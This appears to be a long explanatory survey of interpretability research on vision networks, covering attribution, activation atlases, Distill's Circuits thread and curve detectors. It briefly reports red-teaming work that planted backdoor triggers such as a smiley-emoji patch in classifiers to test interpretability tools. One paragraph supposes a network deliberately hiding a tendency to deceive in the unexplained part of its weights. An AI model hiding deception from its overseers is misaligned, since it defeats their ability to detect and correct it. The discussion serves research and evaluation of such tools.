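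Most attribution methods at the time produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the network's answer. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues objected that a pixel means little on its own and that such maps cover only one class at a time. They calculated attribution from every position in a hidden layer to all 1,000 classes. They also calculated it between hidden layers, so that a reader could pick a feature and see which earlier features contributed to it.

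### Grouping neurons

A person would need hours to go through all the neurons that slightly affect an answer. To shorten the list, the researchers looked for neurons that fire together in the same places. They wrote the activations as a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each neuron, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ W × H

Each row of H lists how strongly each neuron belongs to one group, and the corresponding column of W lists that group's strength at each position. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative entries in W or H. The example above splits exactly into two groups. One combines ear and fur in the proportions 2 to 1 and has strengths of 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions. The other consists of grass alone and appears only on the lawn. A reader can then look at two groups, each with a picture and a location. Six groups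 would need only 4,248 numbers to describe the layer of 100,352 activations.

Allowing negative entries would make the approximation more accurate for the same number of groups, because one group could cancel part of another. The researchers still chose NMF because its groups seemed more independent and meaningful to them, though they did not measure this. The groups also apply only to the image they were computed from.

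NMF suits ReLU networks because their activations are never negative. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), activations in other networks can be negative, so researchers mostly use a variant that allows negative entries in the features but not in their strengths. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies this variant to language models.

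Google released the Lucid library on the same day as the article, in March 2018. Its notebooks let anyone reproduce the visualizations in a web browser, and version 0.3 offered a common interface to 27 vision models. The code last changed in February 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and the project is now archived.

### Can attribution be trusted?

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had doubts about attribution themselves. They wanted reliable displays partly because they hoped people might one day use them to give feedback on a model's reasoning. But when a network's output depends on a combination of features, there may be no correct way to divide the credit among them. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, a + b − 5), and a and b are both 3, so its output is 1. If a rises from 0 to 3 first, the output stays at 0 until b rises too, so b seems to deserve all the credit.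 If b rises first, a seems to deserve it all. The simple formula gives each of them 3, a total of 6 for an output of 1. The researchers thought this was not the main problem for high-level features close to the output, where in their experience attribution had been much more consistent than attribution to pixels.

Later that year, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether an attribution method explains the network at all. (Gilmer had edited the Building Blocks article for *Distill*.) One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized them. In both tests, an explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change.

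Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. The maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed, so those methods passed the test. Input × gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, had mixed results. A bird's outline remained recognizable after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because a pixel of zero gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, so the map partly reproduces the photograph. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

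The Building Blocks formula is the same product, with a hidden layer's activations in place of pixels. Its maps could therefore also mislead by showing where the layer is active instead of what affected the answer. Adebayo and colleagues did not test these displays, and there are reasons to expect them to do better. The displays show which classes a position supports, which depends on the signs, and the signs did respond to the weights. The method also resembles GradCAM, except that GradCAM averages the gradient over all positions. In the last layer before the logits, the logits are a linear function of the activations, so the product is exact. The criticism matters most when someone judges an early layer's attribution map by whether it looks sensible.

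*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes these tests. It accepts that explanations should depend on the weights, but argues that a method can fail for other reasons, such as the choice of task or the removal of signs before the comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can also pass both tests and still be useless in practice. Researchers also test attribution by altering the regions that a method marks as important, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results depend on the size of the regions and on what replaces them.

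Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults in a network so that they knew what interpretability tools should find. For example, pasting a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network classify the image as a bullfrog 95.8 percent of the time. They tested 16 attribution tools on images containing such patches, and most struggled to mark the patch better than an edge detector did.

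Another of their experiments combined attribution and visualization much as Building Blocks did. They doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, selected the ten whose doubling most increased the planted class's score, and visualized them. In that layer, the increase from doubling an activation equals its attribution. These pictures helped people identify the planted trigger less than pictures of the class's output neuron did. However, the researchers selected the neurons by their average effect over ordinary validation images, whereas Building Blocks was meant to explain a single photograph.

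### Mapping a million activations

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues wanted an overview that did not depend on one photograph. Drawing every neuron separately would not provide it, because the network uses neurons in combination. They compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which tell a reader much less about English than its common words do. To find the common combinations, they built an activation atlas:

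1. They ran one million random images from the ImageNet training set through the network and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. An algorithm called UMAP placed the million vectors on a flat map, with similar vectors near one another.
3. They divided the map into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell.
4. They drew an image for each average and labeled it with the class that the cell's activations supported most, using the Building Blocks attribution method.

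The drawing step needed a change to the objective. Normally the program maximizes the dot product of the image's activations h and the target vector v, which means multiplying them neuron by neuron and adding up the results. For the atlas, the researchers multiplied this by a power of the cosine similarity:

score = (h · v) × cosine(h, v)ⁿ

If v is (1, 1), activations of (10, 0) have a dot product with v of 10 and activations of (4, 4) have one of 8, although only (4, 4) has the same proportions as v. With n = 1, the scores are about 7.1 and 8, so (4, 4) scores higher.

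In a middle layer, animal heads occupied one corner of the atlas. Below them came fur, then legs on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which gradually turned into beaches and water. Text, people and fruit had their own regions. Comparing layers suggested how the network combines features. Sand and water were separate in the middle layer, where both supported the class "sandbar", but the final layer had activations that combined them. The regions of a middle layer that were important for "fireboat" contained windows, cranes and water, though the windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly.

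### Predicting mistakes from the map

The researchers also made atlases that compared two classes, placing each activation further left or right according to which class it supported more. Some of these atlases contained features with no obvious connection to either class. The researchers used these features to guess which objects would confuse the network, then pasted a picture of such an object into a photograph and checked how the network classified it.

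| Original class | What the atlas suggested | New class after pasting |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | A round, shiny metal feature, typical of steam locomotives, also serves to detect air tanks | Scuba diver |
| Grey whale | The same feature responds to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth | Great white shark |
| Frying pan | Noodles count as evidence for a wok | Wok |

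When the pasted baseball was larger, the network's answer became "baseball". The noodles exploit a different kind of weakness from the other two patches. Noodles appear with woks more often than with frying pans, probably in the training photographs too, so the network had learned a correlation that does not define a wok. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* compares this to the way a model might pick up social biases.

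Carter, Armstrong and colleagues then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 40 percent of images, or 50 percent when the researchers chose the best corner and size. OpenAI reported that the noodles worked 45 percent of the time and some other patches up to 93 percent. The researchers also tried patches of random noise, to check that the pasted pictures were not working simply by covering the original object.

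These results are better evidence than a convincing picture, because a wrong reading of the atlas would probably have produced a patch that did nothing. But the researchers chose which comparisons to show, acknowledged that many other comparisons yield no such patches, and did not report how many of their guesses failed. Patches that a computer optimizes to fool a network also work much more reliably.

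*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated the search and found similar weaknesses in another network, ResNet18. The program generates artificial patches that fool the network, then looks through 265,457 natural images for those that cause similar activations, and tests the best candidates. It found working patches for all nine earlier attacks of this kind on ImageNet networks, including three from the atlas, and in most cases they contained features similar to those in the original patches. The method works best between similar classes. When the researchers tried to make the network classify clothing as traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the images.

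### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can contain only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, and averaging loses some of those. If a cell contains the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), the program draws their average, (2, 2), which may not correspond to anything in the data. Flattening hundreds of dimensions into two also separates features that belong together. Different settings give different maps, and similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers or two networks, so the atlases are hard to compare. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues tried standard clustering methods instead of a grid, but rejected them partly because the pictures looked worse. Like the tuning of feature visualization, this choice is open to the objection that researchers were selecting for intelligible pictures.

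An overview is enough for some purposes. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) uses atlases to find which tissue features matter in models that analyze microscope images, and expressly does not offer the atlases as explanations of how the models work internally.

OpenAI reported that the atlases had worked better than expected and had made the researchers more optimistic about understanding vision models "in a strong sense". An atlas isn't enough for that kind of understanding, because it shows that the network treats baseball stitching and sharks' teeth alike, but not which earlier neurons detect them or how the weights combine the two. Attribution between layers comes closer, but only for one photograph at a time. A rule that holds for every photograph has to come from the weights, since they stay the same from one photograph to the next.

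## "Zoom In" (2020): three claims about neural networks and a journal to test them in

In 2018 Olah began trying to explain what neurons do by looking at their weights, and the work grew into the project of OpenAI's Clarity team. Gabriel Goh found the first pattern of weights that recurred in different circuits, and Nick Cammarata traced larger circuits through more layers. In March 2020 the team published *Zoom In*, a *Distill* essay explaining the thinking behind this research. *Zoom In* pointed out that most interpretability research looks for a simple explanation of an entire network. It proposed spending thousands of hours on individual neurons and weights instead, and made three "speculative" claims that would justify the effort if true.

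### The three claims

1. Features, which correspond to directions, are the fundamental unit of neural networks. Researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks (universality).

The essay's glossary defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a single number. Even a random combination of neurons qualifies, so the first claim depends on a narrower term, the meaningful feature. A meaningful feature responds, perhaps noisily, to a property of the input that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues claimed that the features in trained networks are typically meaningful. They did not claim that every neuron is meaningful, and they called neurons that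 respond to several unrelated things a major challenge for their program.

A circuit is a part of the network, with features as its nodes and weights as the connections between them. If both features are single neurons in adjacent layers, the connection is simply the weight between those neurons. If they are directions, it is

connection = n₁ × W × n₂ᵀ

Here n₁ and n₂ list each neuron's share in the two features, W is the table of weights between the layers, and the T means that n₂ is a column instead of a row. Suppose a feature consists of two neurons with a share of 0.5 each, and these neurons excite a single later neuron with weights of 4 and 2. The connection is then 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. A convolutional network has one such number for every relative position.

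Olah and colleagues modeled the list on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms, and that cells form much as crystals do. The first two claims survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong version of a belief was worth stating even if it might prove wrong, as Schwann's third claim did.

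"Zoom In" presents its three claims both as empirical descriptions of neural networks and as a normative recommendation of a useful way to think about them. The normative reading makes the claims harder to refute, because features could be a convenient way to describe a network even if they were not its fundamental units.

The research program could continue if universality proved false, but not if either of the other two claims did. Without meaningful features, researchers would not know what a weight connects, and without readable circuits they would have a catalog of features but no account of how the network computes them. Without universality, they could still study one network at a time, but the results would be less useful. Olah and colleagues compared this to a world in which the cells of every species had completely different parts, where biologists might study only a few important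 species. Circuits researchers would likewise have to concentrate on a few networks that matter to society and hope that these did not change every year. If universality were true in its strongest form, they could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features. In 2020 the team had only anecdotal evidence for universality, from a few simple features it had seen in several networks.

### Interpretability as a natural science

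In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn distinguished periods when a scientific community shares a paradigm, and so agrees on what to study and how, from periods when it has none and struggles to be productive. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability lacked a paradigm. Its researchers did not agree on what they were studying, which methods to use or how to judge the results.

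Some machine learning researchers wanted to judge interpretability research with a benchmark, a standard test that would give each method a score. Researchers in human-computer interaction favored user studies. Both mainly measure whether a method is useful, not whether its users learn something true. In the Tübingen experiments described earlier, for example, a participant could choose the right photograph while being wrong about what made the neuron fire.

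Olah and colleagues proposed that researchers study a neural network somewhat as biologists study an organism, and follow the natural sciences in making claims that observation could prove false. Such claims are hard to make about a whole network because it is so complicated, but a circuit may have fewer than a dozen features. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

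Suppose that a car neuron computes

car = max(0, 2 × wheel + 1 × window − 4)

In a photograph with a wheel activation of 3 and a window activation of 2, the car neuron's activation is 4. Setting the wheel weight to zero makes the total −2, so the activation should drop to zero. If it doesn't, the explanation of the circuit is wrong. Olah reported a real test of this kind in the 2020 conference talk. When the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks from InceptionV1, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

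The disadvantage is that each statement covers very little of what a network does. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model into statements about circuits, but they were far from doing so. At the time of the talk, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and Olah said that no one understood any non-trivial neural network.

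The essay also addressed the worry that this research was too qualitative to be scientific. According to Olah and colleagues, the microscope languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, whose drawings included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and it still changed the world. The example is a fair reply to anyone who thinks science has to begin with measurement. But it is not evidence that features resemble cells, because the microscope is famous for the observations that turned out to matter.

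Researchers still disagree about the right standard for judging explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a form of scientific realism, because the field looks for the one true algorithm that explains a network. It notes that significant opposition has pushed the field toward judging explanations by how useful they are for particular purposes. It also suggests that interpretability can build its own safeguards, as psychology did. After many psychology findings failed to replicate, researchers began to register their hypotheses in advance and correct for the number of comparisons they made.

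### Do networks depend on readable neurons?

By 2020 there was a substantial skeptical literature, which the essay acknowledged. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons that are easiest to label are also the ones that a network needs. They calculated how strongly each neuron favored a single class:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

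A neuron with an average activation of 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5. One that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1. The DeepMind researchers then fixed each neuron's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

If the networks depended mainly on selective neurons, removing those neurons should have harmed performance the most. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less harm. In an ImageNet network, removing highly selective neurons was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on selective neurons, or on finding the optimal input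 for a neuron, may be misleading.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need to learn class-selective neurons. Removing neurons from a finished network cannot show this, so they added a term to the training loss that discouraged or encouraged selectivity. Discouraging it improved one network's accuracy on a small version of ImageNet by over 2 percent. In a CIFAR-10 network, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Encouraging selectivity made every network they tested significantly worse.

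These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a network recognizes dogs through a few indispensable dog neurons. They are much weaker evidence against the first claim of *Zoom In*, because a neuron can be meaningful without favoring any class. A curve detector, for example, might respond to cups, wheels and bananas, so its class selectivity would be low even though it is easy to say what it detects. Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 networks came from the early layers, where one would expect such general-purpose features. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured selectivity for features and did not know whether their results would hold for it. Several neurons may also do the same job, in which case removing one reveals little.

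### Textures and invisible patterns

Another objection was that networks recognize objects by their texture and largely ignore their shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed the images to people and to four networks, and counted how often the answers matched the shape and how often they matched the texture.

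| | Shape (percent) | Texture (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither shape nor texture. The networks' tendency to classify by texture seems to come largely from the training images. A network can do well on ImageNet without recognizing whole shapes. Even one that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70 percent of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture uninformative. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81 percent of the time.

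Olah and colleagues replied that many of the skeptical papers were more nuanced than their reputation, and that it had become quite common to believe networks understand only texture. The results for InceptionV1 don't support that belief. The network chose the shape in almost a third of these cases, so it must detect some shapes, and it may also have detected the shape when it chose the texture. Still, the study is a good reason to be careful with labels, and Olah and colleagues admitted that people lacked clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with the object.

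*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) was probably a more serious challenge. It argued that images contain patterns that people cannot see but that help to classify them correctly. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, it calls a feature f useful if the average of y × f(x) over all images x is positive. The feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 for dogs (+1) and −0.2 for cats (−1), so that y × f(x) averages 0.2. If an invisible change to each image can shift the feature by 0.5 in either direction, the worst-case average is −0.3. The feature is useful but not robust, because the adversary can make it indicate the wrong class.

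To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each training image, altered the image very slightly so that an existing network assigned it to that class, and labeled it with that class. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. But a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3 percent of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figure was 87.9 percent. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs and help to classify them.

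Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as networks rely on such patterns, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They also criticized methods, such as feature visualization, that impose assumptions about what an explanation should look like. If they are right, some of the noise that the 2017 method suppressed may have been part of what the neurons detect.

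*Distill* published a discussion of the paper in 2019, with Olah and Goh among the contributors. Goh found that some visible features had leaked into the randomly labeled images, enough to produce a small amount of accuracy. In a second version of the experiment, the new label depended on the original class, so all dogs might be labeled "cat" and the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. Networks trained on these images still scored 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the restricted ImageNet, so leakage cannot be the whole explanation. Another contributor, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples that taught a network nothing general, which shows that not all adversarial examples exploit useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) classes such cases as "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights.

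Some of the patterns may also be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers would give to adversarial images. Their guesses were much better than chance for most of the images.

On balance, the evidence suggests that ordinary networks contain both readable features and patterns that people cannot see. Curve detectors could be exactly what they seem even in a network that also relies on invisible patterns. The essay's evidence on how common readable features are was mostly the team's experience. After thousands of hours of work, the team had come to believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. This experience deserves some weight, but it does not show how much of a network's accuracy depends on the readable part.

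### Can the claims be tested?

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) objected in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* to how the field argued for its conclusions. They listed *Zoom In* among many works that, in their view, based claims about neurons on visualizations or other qualitative evidence alone. A striking picture can make people feel they understand something even when the picture is inaccurate. For example, if a neuron responds to random static, a search for its optimal input may produce a plain gray square instead. To show how researchers could do better, they turned a vague hypothesis into a strong one.

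| Strength | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Very weak | Neurons that respond to particular features are the foundation of how networks work. |
| Weak | If such neurons are important, we should be able to find some. |
| Average | If they are necessary for the best accuracy, removing them should lower it. |
| Strong | Removing curve neurons should lower accuracy on images with curves, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If networks rely more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction should do more damage than removing single neurons. |

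The first claim of *Zoom In* is uncomfortably similar to the very weak hypothesis, since it isn't clear what would show that features are not "fundamental". But the essay's proposal to predict the effects of editing weights is much easier to falsify. In his talk, Olah asked how the team knew that it wasn't fooling itself, and in answer he pointed to edited circuits and to curve detectors that the team had rebuilt by hand. Both sides therefore agreed that claims should be falsifiable, but disagreed about how far the existing work had met that standard. The critics had a point, because the essay left most of the detailed tests to later articles.

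*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that the hypotheses in mechanistic research are now weakly to moderately falsifiable, which is closer to what Leavitt and Morcos asked for. A properly testable claim would still need a stable unit of analysis, interventions with predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

Alignment researchers had another concern, which would remain even if all three claims were true. If researchers could explain 95 percent of a network's weights, the other 5 percent might still contain something dangerous, such as a tendency to deceive. One suggestion was to rebuild the network from only the part they understood and measure how much performance it lost. Another reply was that deception is too complex to end up in the unexplained part by accident. On this view, a network would have to hide it deliberately, and developers could use interpretability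 during training to keep the network from becoming deceptive. This depends on important computations being readable by default, which the results of Ilyas and colleagues give a reason to doubt.

### A journal and a shared microscope

A paper about one small family of neurons is an unusual submission to a machine learning conference, and readers can hardly judge it without looking at many pictures and weights. *Distill*, which Olah and Shan Carter launched in March 2017 while both were at Google Brain, was a natural place for such work. In an announcement of the journal, Nielsen (2017), a member of its steering committee, described the ideal article as one that let readers change a model, test a hypothesis and immediately see the result.

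In their first review of the journal (Distill, 2018), the editors counted 12 papers and more than a million readers. Some articles came with notebooks, which over 6,000 people had opened, about 3 percent of those who viewed these articles. The editors handled peer review on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone could read the exchanges. They worried that their high standards kept researchers from sharing early results.

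The Circuits thread, which opened with *Zoom In*, was an experiment in publishing such results. Distill invited short articles on single circuits or small families of features, along with critical comments from experts in neighboring fields, and warned readers to treat all of it as early exploratory research. Anyone could join the discussion on Slack. By the time of Olah's talk in 2020, the channel had over 300 members, about 20 of them active, and about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits. The thread eventually contained nine articles. Its earlier authors decided which new ones to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. This made publication faster but was a weaker check than review by outsiders.

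Readers could do some of the checking themselves. In April 2020, OpenAI released Microscope, a website with visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in a small set of widely studied vision models (InfoQ, 2020). Each neuron had its own link. OpenAI gave the example of a researcher who suspects that a neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector. Other people could look up all three neurons in seconds. Making the visualizations themselves would take minutes, or hundreds of hours of computing for whole networks. The thread's *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* let readers click on a neuron to see its weights to the 50 most strongly connected neurons in each adjacent layer. Making so many neurons available for inspection was a sensible precaution against cherry-picking, which Leavitt and Morcos also worried about, but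 it did not test hypotheses about what any particular neuron does.

The journal's editors announced a one-year hiatus in July 2021 (Distill, 2021), and it later became indefinite. They were volunteers, and several had burned out. On an early article, they had often spent 50 hours or more helping the writers, and they might then have to reject it. They had also stopped believing in the journal's original purpose of winning academic recognition for unusual formats. They thought that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that a journal did not persuade conservative ones.

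Critics had also accused *Distill* of promoting its own editors, who wrote a considerable share of the articles. The editors replied that few other people had the skills and interest, and that independent colleagues made the decisions on those articles. But the criticism applies to the circuits work in particular, because Olah and Carter, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, had founded the journal. The paper's publication in *Distill* is therefore not strong evidence that outsiders had scrutinized its claims.

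The editors thought most researchers would do better to publish on their own websites. Olah's group began doing so in December 2021, when its first paper on language models appeared in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

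## Curve detectors (2020–2021): reading an algorithm off the weights

The most thorough test of the ideas in *Zoom In* covered only ten neurons in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and edges at a different orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. In the Circuits thread, one article by OpenAI's Clarity team describes what these neurons respond to, and another, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), explains how the weights produce that response.

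The team hoped to persuade people who doubted that such neurons exist at all. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) recalled a longtime colleague saying that all interpretability research was obviously "bullshit". Nearly everyone accepted that image networks detect edges, but many researchers doubted that any neuron really detects ears or cars. Curves lie somewhere in between. They are easy to draw, so the team could make as many test images as it liked. Curve neurons are also close enough to the pixels that a person can follow every connection back to the image. But detecting curves in all kinds of photographs isn't trivial. It was arguably still an unsolved problem for hand-designed software, and nobody had trained InceptionV1 to do it.

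In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves.

| Argument | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Generated images that make each neuron fire strongly |
| Dataset examples | Examined photographs that activate a neuron to different degrees |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves and measured the response |
| Joint tuning | Rotated images that activate one neuron and checked whether the next one took over |
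| Feature implementation | Read the weights from earlier layers |
| Feature use | Checked which later neurons rely on the curve detectors |
| Handwritten circuit | Wrote the weights of a replacement from scratch |

None of these methods is specific to curves. Neuroscientists had long used photographs, drawn stimuli and tuning curves to study living neurons, and Olah and colleagues thought their evidence met the standards of that field. Neuroscience has no real equivalent to reading and rewriting weights, because nobody can list the strengths of all the connections in a brain.

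### What makes neuron 3b:379 fire

Feature visualization produced curves every time, even with a diversity term added to make the images differ from one another. If a neuron responded about as strongly to something else, that would probably have appeared too. But these images show only what activates a neuron most strongly, so the team also studied one neuron, number 379 in layer 3b, across its full range of activations.

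Before the ReLU, the weighted sum of neuron 3b:379 averages about −200. The neuron fires only when this sum rises above zero, which happens in 11 percent of cases, and strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones. The photographs that activated it most strongly contained curves like the one in its visualization. Curves that were too flat or slightly off in orientation activated it more weakly. Sums near zero came mostly from images without arcs, such as straight lines, and the most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

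Many of the photographs at the top of the range showed clocks, so 3b:379 might have been a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379 and visualized the result. The visualizations showed that curves had caused the activation. They are approximate because, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, the combined weights ignore the ReLU in a small intermediate step between the previous layer and the neuron.

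Nick Cammarata then labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample contained equal numbers of images from each 100-unit band of activation, and the labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve". Activation differed clearly between labels. But Cammarata had seen no curve in many of the images that activated the neuron. The attribution displays revealed subtle curves in many of these images, and the team suggested that 3b:379 was a "superhuman" curve detector in these cases.

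That is possible, since Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. But the reasoning is partly circular. The displays come from the activations and weights that made the neuron fire, and the largest of those weights form a curve, so the displays would tend to show something curved even if a new viewer could find no curve in the photograph. A second person labeling the same images would have been a better check.

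### Is expected activation a fair measure?

Sampling equally from every activation band hides how rare strong activations are. When the team weighted each band by how often it occurs, strong activations were too rare to see on the chart. Most of the images labeled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all.

A researcher would normally judge a detector by its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall, the share of real cases that it detects. A precision-recall curve shows both at different thresholds. The team decided against one because the neuron is inactive for most images, and even a few labeling errors among so many images would dominate the recall. It calculated how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's average output instead:

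contribution = activation × probability of that activation

Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total, which is called the expected activation. An invented neuron shows how much the choice of measure matters:

| Activation | Images | Images with curves | Images × activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,900 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 50,000 |

This neuron fires for all 150 curves, so its recall is 100 percent. If someone mistakenly labels 2 percent of the inactive cases as curves, that adds 178 apparent misses, and the measured recall drops to 150/328, or 46 percent. Only 150 of the 1,100 cases in which the neuron fires are curves, so its precision is 14 percent. Yet those curves account for 52,500 of its 100,000 units of activation, or 52.5 percent.

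The team's choice is reasonable for measuring what the neuron passes on to later layers, which multiply its activation by their weights, so a strong activation counts for more. The objection to recall is also good, but it doesn't apply to precision, which ignores the cases where the neuron is inactive. Publishing the labels for each band of activation partly made up for this. The more serious limitation is that expected activation can't reveal missed curves, because a curve that fails to activate the neuron contributes zero.

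Even by the team's measure, 45 percent of the activation came from images without a labeled curve. The team attributed this to labeling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. That may well be right, but many skeptics would want more evidence than the 55 percent that came from images with a labeled curve.

### Drawing and rotating curves

Drawn curves need no labeling, because whoever draws them already knows their orientation and radius. The team varied both and measured the response of each neuron. Simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. This is a little less surprising than it sounds, because an exponential distribution has far more extreme values than a bell curve. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and the shape's color and whether it was filled made little difference.

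The neurons respond to curvature and not only to orientation. When the team gradually rounded off drawings of sharp corners, the neurons' activation rose. A sharp corner produced some activation when one of its sides ran along the preferred curve. Straight lines also activated the neurons partially within a narrow range of angles, which makes sense if a line is a curve with an infinite radius.

The same drawings showed that barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift an activation by several standard deviations, so a neuron can detect curves and still be easy to fool. The team had varied only those two properties and expected that someone free to change every pixel could cause much larger shifts. It found the same fragility in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer.

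For the joint tuning test, the team rotated photographs that activated one of the neurons. Its activation fell gradually on either side of its preferred orientation, while the neuron for the neighboring orientation became more active. The ten neurons cover the circle unevenly, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill these gaps. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to find further curve features that no single neuron represents.

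### From small curves to larger ones

The experiments so far treat the neuron as a sealed box with an input and an output. The weights show how the box works. Edge detectors in the earliest layers combine into short pieces of line, and these combine into lines and small curves in layer 3a. The small curves and lines then combine into the larger curves of 3b. (A 2025 study, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, describes a similar progression from lines to curves in a newer type of network.)

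A five-by-five grid of weights connects each curve detector in 3a to each one in 3b. If the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. Each short piece of a large curve resembles a small curve running in the same direction, and the 3b detector uses the grid to add up the evidence for these pieces. If the two detectors prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

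A smaller grid is enough to see how this works. Suppose one early neuron detects small arches and another detects small bowls, which are arches turned upside down. Both connect to a later neuron for large arches. The small-arch neuron has these weights:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Center | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The small-bowl neuron has the same weights with the opposite sign. The later neuron's bias is −3, and each early neuron activates at 1 wherever it detects its shape.

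| Image | Weighted sum plus bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Large arch (small arches at top middle, center left and center right) | 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Large arch without its right side | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Three small arches side by side along the top | 0 + 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| Large bowl (small bowls at center left, bottom middle and center right) | −2 + 0 − 2 − 3 = −7 | 0 |

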